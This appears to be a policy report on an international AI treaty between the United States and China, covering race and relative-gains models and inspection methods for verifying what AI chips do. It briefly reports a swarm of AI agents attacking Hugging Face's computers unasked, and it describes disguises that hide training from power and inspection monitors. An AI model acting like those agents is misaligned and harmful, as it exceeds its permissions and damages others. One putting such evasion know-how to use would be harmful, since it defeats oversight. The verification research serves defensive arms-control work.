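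Amodei accepts much of this argument. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the claim that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down "absolutely correct". His company, Anthropic, wants a bigger lead, and argues in a policy paper that action against smuggled chips and distillation might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" for the United States and its allies. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors, though that does not make the strategic argument wrong.

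A lead's value as insurance is uncertain. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities the lead must cover, how long it must last, and how a slightly better model turns into military dominance. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. If the lead is only a few months, as some of the measurements suggest, it would give Washington little time to discover a secret project and respond.

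### Why Beijing might refuse

A freeze at present levels would come at a bad time for China, whose shortage of chips is partly a result of American export controls. By signing the treaty, China would be agreeing to make the effects of those controls permanent. Even under a low common ceiling, which looks fairer, the United States would still have better existing models and far more chips to run them on.

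China's own advantages may be growing. It has abundant electricity, and its models are often cheaper to use than American ones and by some measures just as capable, as The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) notes. If Chinese factories produce many more chips around 2030, China could run them on its surplus power and train at a scale that is now out of reach. A ceiling signed today would forbid this just as it became possible. Cheap electricity and cheap models would still help China sell inference, but they would not help it reach the frontier.

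The risk of losing access to foreign models gives Beijing another reason for caution. In June, the American government demanded that Anthropic stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no practical way to check who its users were, so it took both models offline worldwide. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), an opinion article in the state newspaper China Daily, compared the demand to Cold War tactics. If a treaty set a ceiling below the level of existing models, China could not train replacements for American models that Washington withdrew.

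Chinese officials mostly appeal to rights and fairness. When Washington warned companies in 2025 about using Huawei's chips, a Foreign Ministry spokesman promised to defend China's "right to development", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025).

These arguments are strong against a freeze at present levels or a low ceiling that leaves export controls in place. They are weaker against a ceiling at the American level, which would not constrain China until it had caught up but would stop the United States at once.

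### Slower development with tighter export controls

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) tried to combine restraint with an American lead. He wrote that two developments had convinced him to slow down: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety research. He defines pacing as developers taking enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirming that they have, which does not require halting training.

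Amodei says developers could slow down without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". That would require slowing China as well. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation. He argues that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" because it gives them "breathing room" to go slower (TechRadar, *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*).

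The earlier illustration shows why he needs both parts. If the leader slowed from fivefold growth a year to threefold and the follower did not, the follower would catch up in about four and a half years. If export controls also held the follower to threefold growth, the ratio would stay at ten to one. The plan would then work much like a freeze at present levels, except that both countries would keep advancing and China would not have agreed to it.

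Amodei wants cooperation with Beijing. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes his four levels of coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. He considers an agreed pause unlikely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that he still thought stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and that the United States should coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

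Beijing reacted quickly to the first essay. On 13 September, an editorial in the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. The newspaper accused Amodei of trying to curb Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to NDTV, and argued that excluding China from innovation would itself raise the risk of losing control of AI. The next day, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, The Korea Times reports.

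The Global Times offered no evidence of Amodei's motives, but it was right about the effect he intends, since he openly wants China to stay behind. Chinese hostility to this plan does not show that people in China dismiss the dangers of AI. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* reports that some Chinese coverage of an earlier Amodei essay was sympathetic and described him as "gentle and elegant", even though he also supported export controls then.

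It is unclear what China would gain from the plan. Beijing would be coordinating the pace of AI development with a government that was restricting its access to chips in order to stay ahead. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei's earlier writing for ignoring the security dilemma, in which a country takes steps to defend itself, its rival sees them as aggression, and both end up less safe. But the export controls that make a slowdown less attractive to China may also be necessary for Washington to accept one.

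### Relative gains

Two states may both benefit from an agreement, yet one may refuse because the other would benefit more. Political scientists call this the problem of relative gains. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that states behave this way because no world government protects them, so a partner's larger gain could later become a military threat.

In 1988, Joseph Grieco expressed the idea in a formula, U = V − k(W − V). U is the state's utility, V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds falling behind. For a state that cares only about its own gain, k is zero. k grows as the partner appears more dangerous.

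A large enough shared danger can outweigh the leader's relative loss from a common ceiling, though it does not reduce that loss. Suppose the ceiling takes 10 units of advantage from the United States and gives 10 to China, while the lower risk of disaster is worth G to each. The United States then gains G − 10 and China gains G + 10, a difference of 20 whatever the value of G. By the formula, the United States should sign if G is greater than 10 + 20k. That threshold is 10 when k is 0, 30 when k is 1, and 70 when k is 3.

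Later work narrowed the theory. Duncan Snidal showed that relative gains matter most between two rivals and less as more states take part. Robert Powell argued that they matter when a state could use its gains to fight. Both conditions make cooperation on frontier AI hard, because two countries dominate the field and both expect the technology to have military uses.

The comparison also depends on what each government expects to happen without a treaty. If the United States expects its lead to grow and China expects to catch up, even a freeze at present levels looks like a loss to both. At least one of these forecasts must be wrong, but each government can refuse a treaty for as long as it believes its own.

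### The race model

In *Racing to the precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build AI in which the winner may destroy everyone. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus caution builds the AI first. The winner's caution is the probability that its AI is safe. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

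Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and let d be the leader's advantage in capability and s the leader's caution. The follower can overtake by reducing its own caution to just below s − d, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − d. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − d, which means that s is at most d/e. The leader can therefore be as cautious as d/e, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken.

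If enmity is at its maximum of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses caution of 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of only 0.1, the chance rises to 90 per cent. If the lead stays at 0.3 but enmity falls to 0.5, the chance drops to 40 per cent. With the same lead and enmity of 0.3 or below, the leader can be fully cautious.

This supports Amodei's claim that a lead gives the leader room to be careful. It also suggests that common ceilings are risky, because if a treaty brought the two countries level and then collapsed, they would start a closer race than before. But reducing enmity makes as much room for caution as widening the lead does. If export controls doubled both the gap and the enmity, the leader would have no more room for caution than before.

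Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams can take greater risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, partly because close rivals then know how close they are. But the teams in their model cannot agree to stop, so the finding does not count against inspections under a treaty.

### Does shared danger remove the problem?

In reply to the American objection, Scher and colleagues at MIRI acknowledge that giving up the country's technological lead is a drawback of their agreement, but argue that racing towards superintelligence is riskier still. If developers cannot control what they build, the leader suffers the same disaster as everyone else, and its lead only determines whose laboratory causes it. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction enough to justify stopping.

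*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the premise that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. Such an advantage would give rivals a reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Gaining it would also require capabilities to grow extremely fast, which is when developers are most likely to lose control. On this account, states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but fears the other will not hold back.

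In the race model, a disaster leaves every team with nothing, yet the teams still cut corners. This shared danger is their only reason for caution, and it reduces corner-cutting but doesn't eliminate it, at least when no team can stop racing.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build AI, to which the option of stopping can be added. The winner gains a prize V if its AI is safe, both sides suffer damage D if it is not, and the winner pays a cost I to build it. For example, if V is 100, D is 200, I is 10, and the AI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe whoever builds it, the winner's expected payoff is 60 − 80 − 10 = −30, and the loser's is −80. If both stop, each gets zero.

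With these numbers, each side does best to stop if the other stops and to build first if the other builds, which is the trust dilemma. Convincing both governments of the danger would make a treaty worth having, but each would still need to know that the other had stopped. Greater damage would not weaken the incentive to beat a rival who was going to build anyway, because the damage would be equally likely whoever won.

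The result changes if each side thinks it is the safer builder. Suppose each believes its own AI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent. The expected loss from coming second is now 120 instead of 80, so the benefit of being first rises from 50 to 90. If D doubles to 400, the benefit rises to 130, so a greater shared danger makes each side more eager to build first. A side that puts its own chance at 90 per cent would prefer building to a treaty, since with the original D it expects a payoff of 60 from building.

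Amodei and MIRI disagree largely because they estimate that probability differently. Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first, and he has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Scher and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, so they think who builds it matters much less.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines when two unequal countries would choose to pause. The answer depends on the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and uncertainty about the technology. A leader may be able to pause because it is ahead, while the follower is tempted to cut corners to catch up. A New Indian Express columnist, applying the model to Amodei's essay, writes that this outcome disappears if the follower expects a catastrophe to do more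 harm, but not if it simply has fewer chips.

American leaders currently describe the benefits of leading in AI as enormous and the danger as small. Treasury Secretary Bessent has said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", and Trump has called fear of AI a "hoax". If they believe this, a danger shared with China has little effect on how they weigh a limit, however large that danger is.

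## How could inspectors check what declared chips are doing?

Even when inspectors know where all of the declared AI chips are, they still need to establish what kind of work the chips are doing. This is called chip-use verification, and it is a separate problem from finding undeclared chips. Under MIRI's draft, for example, inspectors would have to distinguish the permitted use of existing models from a training run above 10^24 FLOP.

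Computation leaves no lasting physical trace for inspectors to find. Enriching uranium, by contrast, leaves tiny particles on walls and equipment, which inspectors can collect on a cloth and analyse years later. A chip's power use changes as it works, but those changes are lost unless someone records them at the time, and the next job overwrites the chip's memory. A state also has to store the uranium it enriches, whereas training produces only a file. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Training and inference are also hard to tell apart on a chip because both consist of basic arithmetic, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

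Inspectors therefore have to watch the work as it happens or demand records that an operator can't easily forge. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two goals for inspectors at known data centres: to confirm that the declared work took place, and that it accounts for nearly all of the chips' time.

The amount of unexplained chip time inspectors can tolerate depends on the treaty's ceiling. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, 1 per cent of that capacity would reach MIRI's ceiling in about two and a half days, but would take more than three years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. A method that accounts for 99 per cent of the site's work could therefore rule out a secret frontier run, but not a breach of MIRI's ceiling.

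### Inspectors, cameras and staff

The simplest method is to let inspectors read the code running on the chips. This needs no new technology, but it exposes some of a developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart think governments may come to guard such code and model weights as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. They stress that an operator who gives inspectors more access can install less verification equipment. Even inspectors who can read the code may struggle to confirm that it is the code the chips are running.

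Cameras can confirm that nobody adds, removes or rewires chips, but they can't show what software is running, so they mainly protect other methods from tampering. Inspectors can also check that chips have no power, which proves that the chips aren't training anything.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras, and three include re-running declared work. They consider monitoring declared chips a solvable problem, because a site's electricity can be cut off if inspectors can't resolve a doubt. They also argue that lowering the compute threshold would not in itself weaken this monitoring, because inspectors would monitor each chip individually. This is true of a shutdown but less true of methods that leave a few per cent of the work unexplained, since that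 is enough for a forbidden training run if the threshold is low. However, a shutdown would also stop the permitted inference that the other methods are meant to protect.

People who work on AI could also give evidence. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programmes and regular staff interviews, which could start sooner than most technical methods because they need no new hardware. But a government could limit a violation to a small group of vetted people, and as AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer employees will know what a data centre is doing.

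### Measuring power

A chip's power use follows a recognisable pattern during training. It drops briefly at the end of each step, when the chip updates the weights, because the update depends more on memory speed than on calculation. Inference doesn't update the weights, so it doesn't produce this drop.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded it running 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From five seconds of data, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. They then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 per cent. When they trained the detector on three disguises and tested it on the one left out, it caught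 at least 99 per cent of the hidden training for three of the four disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the hardest one. Adding a check for the weight update raised detection of that disguise to at least 98 per cent.

Chips also report their own power use, temperature and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used these readings to classify what chips were doing with 98.2 per cent accuracy and no extra equipment. But the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could forge them or replay old ones. Inspectors can avoid this problem by using their own sensors, though these must be protected from tampering.

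A detector trained to recognise AI training may miss a disguise that nobody anticipated. Scher and Thiergart therefore proposed recording the permitted work and investigating anything that differs from the recording. The inspector needs access to the code while making the recording, but only the power readings afterwards. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test of the idea on one H200 GPU in November. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

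If the operator secretly trains while the inspector is recording the reference, the monitor can end up classifying training as normal and raise no alarm. Kimpson also used a very small model, with 168 million weights, and did not test disguises adjusted to beat this particular monitor. One false alarm every 8.8 hours on each chip would mean about 27,000 a day across 10,000 chips, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips before investigating.

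A single power meter for a whole site would be easier to install and would reveal less. In a large training run, thousands of chips switch in step between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a site and detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings. They tried eight disguises, and only one defeated the detector. Even the strongest form of that disguise hid at most 13 per cent of runs from a full day of monitoring.

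In small experiments, that disguise increased the computation needed for the same result by 93 to 267 per cent, which would be a heavy burden for a frontier run. But a cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach MIRI's ceiling in about three days without a disguise, and in about 11 days even with the largest increase. The meter also detects regular cycles rather than training itself, so other cyclical work sets it off. None of these experiments measured a working AI data centre.

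### Limiting and recording network traffic

To train a large model, developers usually copy it onto many groups of chips and give each group different data. After every step, the groups combine their corrections to the weights, which requires an enormous amount of communication between them. For inference, a group only has to receive prompts and send back answers. Scher and Thiergart would use this difference by dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods.

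They illustrate the idea with Llama 3.1, a model from Meta with 405 billion weights. One set of corrections to those weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, and a training step lasted about 6.2 seconds, so each pod would have to send about 131 gigabytes a second. For inference, the same pod might read 40,000 tokens a second, which at 17 bits per token is 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less than for training.

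Developers can narrow the gap by exchanging corrections less often and compressing them. If each technique reduced the traffic a hundredfold, training would need only 13 megabytes a second. Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, which would make even this training about 100 times slower. Under that limit, loading Llama would take 75 days, so operators would occasionally need a faster connection. Inference with images or video might also exceed the limit.

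The main attraction of the networking limit is privacy, since inspectors would check cables and network equipment without seeing any code. But the limit would not restrict training inside a single pod. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 128 H100s perform 10^23 FLOP, MIRI's whole allowance for post-training, in about 23 days. They reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about seven months. The limit would therefore prevent frontier runs much more reliably than small breaches.

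Inspectors could also record network traffic. Baker and colleagues examine devices that would tap the links between servers, which can carry about 100 gigabytes per second. A tap that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so inspectors could keep only random samples. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such data that a cluster ran only the declared program.

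Recording traffic at the edge of a data centre is easier because there is much less of it. A 2025 Oxford report by Harack and colleagues proposed doing this with "digital perimeters". In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, that report also has one of the broadest sets of checks on declared chips, including inspectors, cameras, limits on links and mechanisms on the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway based on the same principle. For every message entering or leaving, the gateway calculates a hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the message. The inspectors keep the hashes while the operator keeps the messages, so if inspectors later ask for a message, they can use its hash to tell whether the operator has substituted another.

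The gateway would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out of the data centre over the network, though it would not prevent the training itself. It would also give inspectors a reliable record to check against the operator's declarations. Cankaya and colleagues have not built it, but they estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

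### Re-running a sample of declared work

A treaty could require operators to log everything needed to repeat each piece of work, so that inspectors can test what operators declare. Inspectors would choose some pieces at random, repeat them on trusted machines and compare the results. For training, the operator would save the weights at regular intervals, and inspectors would repeat the training between two saved versions. For inference, inspectors would run a sample of prompts through the declared model.

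Suppose an operator has 10,000 H100s and declares that they spent a day answering prompts with an existing model. The log has an entry for each hour on each eight-chip server, or 30,000 entries in all. In 300 of those entries, the chips were really training a forbidden model, so the operator has invented the prompts and answers. If a share p of the log is false and inspectors re-run k randomly chosen entries, the probability that they pick at least one false entry is

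P = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Here p is 0.01. The chance that one sample misses the false entries is 0.99, so the chance that all 300 miss them is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of catching the operator that day. For the same chance, they would need 29 samples if 10 per cent of the log were false, and about 3,000 if 0.1 per cent were false.

The method is efficient for very large sites because the number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the log. In this example, re-running 300 entries takes 2,400 chip-hours, so the inspectors would need about 100 chips of their own to finish within a day. They can also take new samples each day. An operator using 1 per cent of its chips would need about 290 days to reach MIRI's ceiling, and inspectors who re-ran one entry a day would have an almost 95 per cent chance of catching it before then.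 At Colossus 2, 1 per cent of the chips could reach the ceiling in two and a half days, so the inspectors would need hundreds of samples a day.

This calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise a false entry when they re-run it. If they recognise it with probability q, the formula becomes P = 1 − (1 − pq)^k. With q at 0.5, the chance of detection in the example falls from 95 to 78 per cent. If the operator can forge entries perfectly, q is zero and taking more samples doesn't help. More research on forgery would therefore improve the method more than extra sampling would.

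Baker and colleagues discuss several kinds of forgery an operator might attempt, such as joining records from separate training runs or submitting a program that inserts prepared results instead of calculating them. Inspectors can make this harder by requiring random starting weights and a random order for the training data, and by testing whether the model has memorized its most recent training data. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences, and new attacks may get past them.

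An operator could also describe its work truthfully but exaggerate how long it took. Chips run at anywhere from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of their theoretical maximum speed, depending on the task and the software. Inspectors would have to estimate how quickly an efficient operator could have finished, and treat any extra time declared as unexplained.

Even when an operator reports its work accurately, rerunning that work may not give exactly the same result, because tiny variations in how chips carry out arithmetic can change it. If one accurate entry in 1,000 failed to match, 300 checks a day would produce at least one false alarm on about one day in four. Baker and colleagues think operators can remove this variation with little overhead for inference, but training is harder.

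In principle, the inspectors learn only whether each entry matches, but the trusted machines would hold a country's models and code, so both sides have to trust the facility that houses them. The inspecting side could supply and protect the chips while the inspected side controlled everything that left the site. The facility would need to exist before inspections began.

### Mechanisms built into chips

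Chips could log their own activity. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that their built-in software should copy the weights in memory at random moments and store a hash of each copy. Inspectors would examine a random selection of chips and ask the operator for the training records that account for the hashes. They would also look for physical signs of tampering, so an operator who disabled the logging would risk being caught.

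The same sampling logic gives the number of inspections needed, with p now roughly the share of the world's chips that took part in the forbidden run. Shavit calculated that inspectors would have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days if they checked about 232,000 chips a year. If one person could check 1,000 chips a year, the work would need 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

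That estimate assumed a world stock of 30 million H100-equivalents. By the same formula, inspectors would need about 1.5 million checks to detect a run that exceeded MIRI's ceiling by 10^24 FLOP among the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed in May 2026. This would take about 1,500 inspectors, whose cost would still be modest compared with that of the chips, but the number needed would grow with every year's chip production.

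A bigger difficulty is that the operator possesses the chips and may be able to break their security. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's main security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers often cannot repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing even four million H100s would cost $120 billion. In a treaty between the United States and China, each side would also have to consider whether the other's chip designers had hidden a way around the controls.

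Some of the necessary technology already exists. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have introduced or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without either seeing the other's secrets. The UK's AISI has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test a model for safety. Everyone involved wanted the pilot to work, so it is weak evidence of how well the technology would withstand a hostile government.

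Scher and Thiergart favor starting with a separate, secure processor beside each AI chip. Both would sit in a sealed box that would disable the chip if anyone tampered with the box. The processor could check the chip's memory against the operator's declarations or restrict which other chips it communicates with. Because the processor is simpler than an AI chip, governments could vet it more easily, and some versions would fit existing hardware.

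Another option is a chip that can run models but not train them. MIRI noted in March 2026 that the market for specialised inference chips is growing, but thought a determined state might still find a way to train models on them. Manufacturers would have to design chips specifically to prevent training.

| Method | What it can establish | What inspectors learn | Development time estimated by Scher and Thiergart in 2024 |
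|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Number and condition of chips; kind of work, if inspectors read the code | Layout of the site, and possibly code and weights | Could begin almost immediately |
| Power readings compared with approved work | Whether chips depart from the approved work | Power use, plus code during the reference recording | Less than 2 years |
| Limits on links between pods | That pods cannot efficiently train together | Cabling and network equipment | Less than 2 years |
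| Re-running declared work | Whether declarations are true | Ideally only whether the results match | 1 to 5 years |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Whether the chip keeps to agreed rules | Whatever the parties agree to report | 2 to 5 years |

These estimates assume serious investment. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, look for methods that could work within about a year, including checks on what exported chips are used for. They suggest that these methods could later support international agreements. But Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the methods based on chips, network taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. For a treaty in the next year or two, inspectors would have to rely heavily on access to sites, code and staff.

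### Why training thresholds are a weakening proxy

Even perfect knowledge of training runs would be less useful to inspectors than it used to be. Scher and Thiergart based their analysis on the size of pre-training runs but warned in 2024 that size was unlikely to remain a sufficient proxy for danger. They expected substantial danger to come from post-training and from inference with existing models, both of which can make a model more capable without another pre-training run.

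Reinforcement learning makes it harder to say what counts as training. Suppose a model attempts each problem ten times and learns only from its best attempt. Generating ten attempts takes 20 FLOP per weight for each token in the attempt the developer keeps, and learning from it takes another six. About 77 per cent of the computation is therefore ordinary inference. If a treaty counts only the learning, the developer can report less than a quarter of the computation behind the improvement. If the treaty counts everything, inspectors have to find out which attempts the developer used for training, perhaps months afterwards and in another data centre. MIRI's separate cap on post-training depends on settling this question.

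Reinforcement learning weakens several of the inspection methods. Limits on the links between pods would not stop a pod from generating practice answers, as Scher and Thiergart acknowledge. Inspectors could not fix a random order for the training data in advance, because the model produces the data as it learns. Power sensors might still detect updates to the weights, but these updates would take up a smaller share of the training time.

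Re-running is more reliable, provided that the operator's log shows where all the training data came from. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that operators log their training data for review and that, if a treaty limits synthetic data, inspectors use software to detect AI-written text. Inspectors would then see much more of a developer's methods than they would by counting FLOP.

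### What it would take to monitor inference

An operator could obey every limit on training while using its existing models to design better training methods. In August 2025 MIRI judged that inference by existing models did not obviously threaten its scheme. If so, inspectors only have to confirm that chips are running inference and can ignore the content. In 2026, however, the leading laboratories reported that AI was doing part of their research, and Amodei gave this as one of his reasons for slowing down. MIRI's draft restricts research into better training methods, but inspectors would have to find it among billions of permitted answers.

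The threat is smaller under a treaty than in an unrestricted laboratory, because researchers have to test their ideas and the treaty would forbid large experiments. But MIRI's draft exempts runs below 10^22 FLOP from approval and supervision, and researchers could test some ideas at that scale. MIRI's judgement therefore looks weaker than it did in 2025, though the laboratories' reports do not show how much progress AI could make without large training runs.

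To monitor inference, inspectors would need to know which models an operator was running. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights of advanced models in a few well-protected data centres and monitoring those closely. This would not work for open-weight models, whose weights are already public, although running them at large scale would still take many chips. Once inspectors knew which model an operator had declared, they could re-run a sample of prompts to confirm that it had produced the answers. They could also check that the model had a declared training history.

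Inspectors would also need to know what the answers were about. Power sensors and limits on links can't distinguish a model that is improving a training algorithm from one that is fixing a shop's website. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, a pod of 128 H100s can generate about 8,000 tokens a second, or 700 million a day. People could read only a tiny fraction of this, and much of it would be private or commercially sensitive.

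An AI system trusted by both sides could read the text and report only suspected violations. Scher and Thiergart think this would be useful but would depend on favourable advances in AI. Mistakes would be a serious problem because forbidden AI research can look much like ordinary programming. If a service gave 200 million answers a day and the system wrongly flagged one in 1,000, inspectors would face 200,000 false alarms a day.

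Developers could instead train models to refuse work that would violate the treaty. Scher and Thiergart thought this would probably be feasible for 2024 models after a few years of research, but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. It would also offer little protection against the operator itself because, as MIRI points out, no existing defence stops a determined attacker with the weights from bypassing such training.

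## Could a secret project be found in time?

Inspectors can only check chips they know about, so a state could sign the treaty, open its known data centres to inspectors and train a forbidden model somewhere else. Whether the other parties could prevent this depends partly on how likely they are to detect a secret project, and how soon. It also depends on breakout time, the time a state would need to produce the forbidden model after it starts to break the treaty or leaves it.

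The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a country would need to make enough uranium or plutonium for a bomb. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep that time above a year. To stop a secret AI project, the other parties would have to find it, confirm what they had found and act before it finished:

detection time + confirmation time + response time < breakout time.

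If a state leaves the treaty openly, detection takes no time. But the state can then use all its chips instead of only the hidden ones, so its breakout time is also shorter.

Other governments can start looking for a secret project well before training begins, because the project needs chips, a building, electricity and staff, and they may notice any of these. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they have a 5 per cent chance each month of noticing a hidden site. If the training run takes 12 days and they can look only during the run, their chance of finding the site is about 2 per cent. If they can also look during the six months it takes to equip the site, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95^6.4, or 28 per cent. A site that operates for two years has a 71 per cent chance of being discovered.

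### Registering existing chips

Under Article V of MIRI's draft, each party has 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and bring it into a declared facility. It must also give the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) a register of these chips that lists their location, type, number, serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The party must update the register at least every 90 days and get the CTB's approval before moving any chips. Broken chips stay on the register until the CTB certifies their destruction. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely for permitted work.

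The 16-chip limit applies to memory as well as computing speed. Chips in separate buildings count as one cluster if fast links connect them or if they work on the same task. Without this rule, an owner could split a large cluster into small ones and declare none of them.

Each government would look for undeclared clusters at home, and the other parties would check that it had searched honestly. A government can order owners to report their chips, question technicians and demand sales records from chip designers and server makers. Foreign inspectors would see at least a sample of those records. Baker and colleagues point out that suppliers of other data-centre equipment also have documents that could reveal an undeclared site.

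Electricity use is another clue. One H100 uses up to 700 watts, and a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much power as a small city. Satellite images can show the substations and transmission lines that supply it. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit every site with unusually high power use, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants, to confirm that it is what it appears to be.

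The draft also relies on whistleblowers. Even a carefully compartmentalised project would employ many people, some of whom might report it. Article X requires parties to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and to offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to be more useful for checking on foreign governments than for a government's domestic searches, because foreign inspectors have few other ways to learn about a state project.

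If a party has credible information about a suspected site, it can request a challenge inspection. Once the Executive Council approves the request, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Other parties may watch the site in the meantime and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year, so parties can use them only to follow up leads from other methods.

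Under Appendix D of the draft, authorities should start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would spend the rest of the first two years looking for clusters of 16 to 100. But Article V gives parties 120 days to register everything, so a register submitted on time could still lack some of the smallest clusters.

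### How fast a hidden cluster could work

Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip limit partly by calculating how long such a cluster would take to reach the training thresholds. In 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 working at half its peak speed performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.58 × 10^16. The time to reach the Monitored Threshold is therefore

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

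A run at the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or two years. These assumptions favour the violator, since every run would take two and a half times as long in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of peak speed. The table extends the calculation to larger clusters and to a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's. Its last column shows whether Scher and colleagues think authorities could find a site of each size.

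| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Could authorities find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 1,000 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 160 years | Difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 16 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 19 months | Probably |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 58 days | Yes, hard to hide |

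The deadlines in Appendix D are close to the times in the third column. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs almost 12 days to reach the ceiling, and authorities are meant to find it by day 10. A cluster of 100 needs 117 days, and its deadline is day 100. But each deadline is early enough only for the smallest clusters in its group. A cluster of 5,000 could reach the ceiling in little more than two days, about a week before its deadline.

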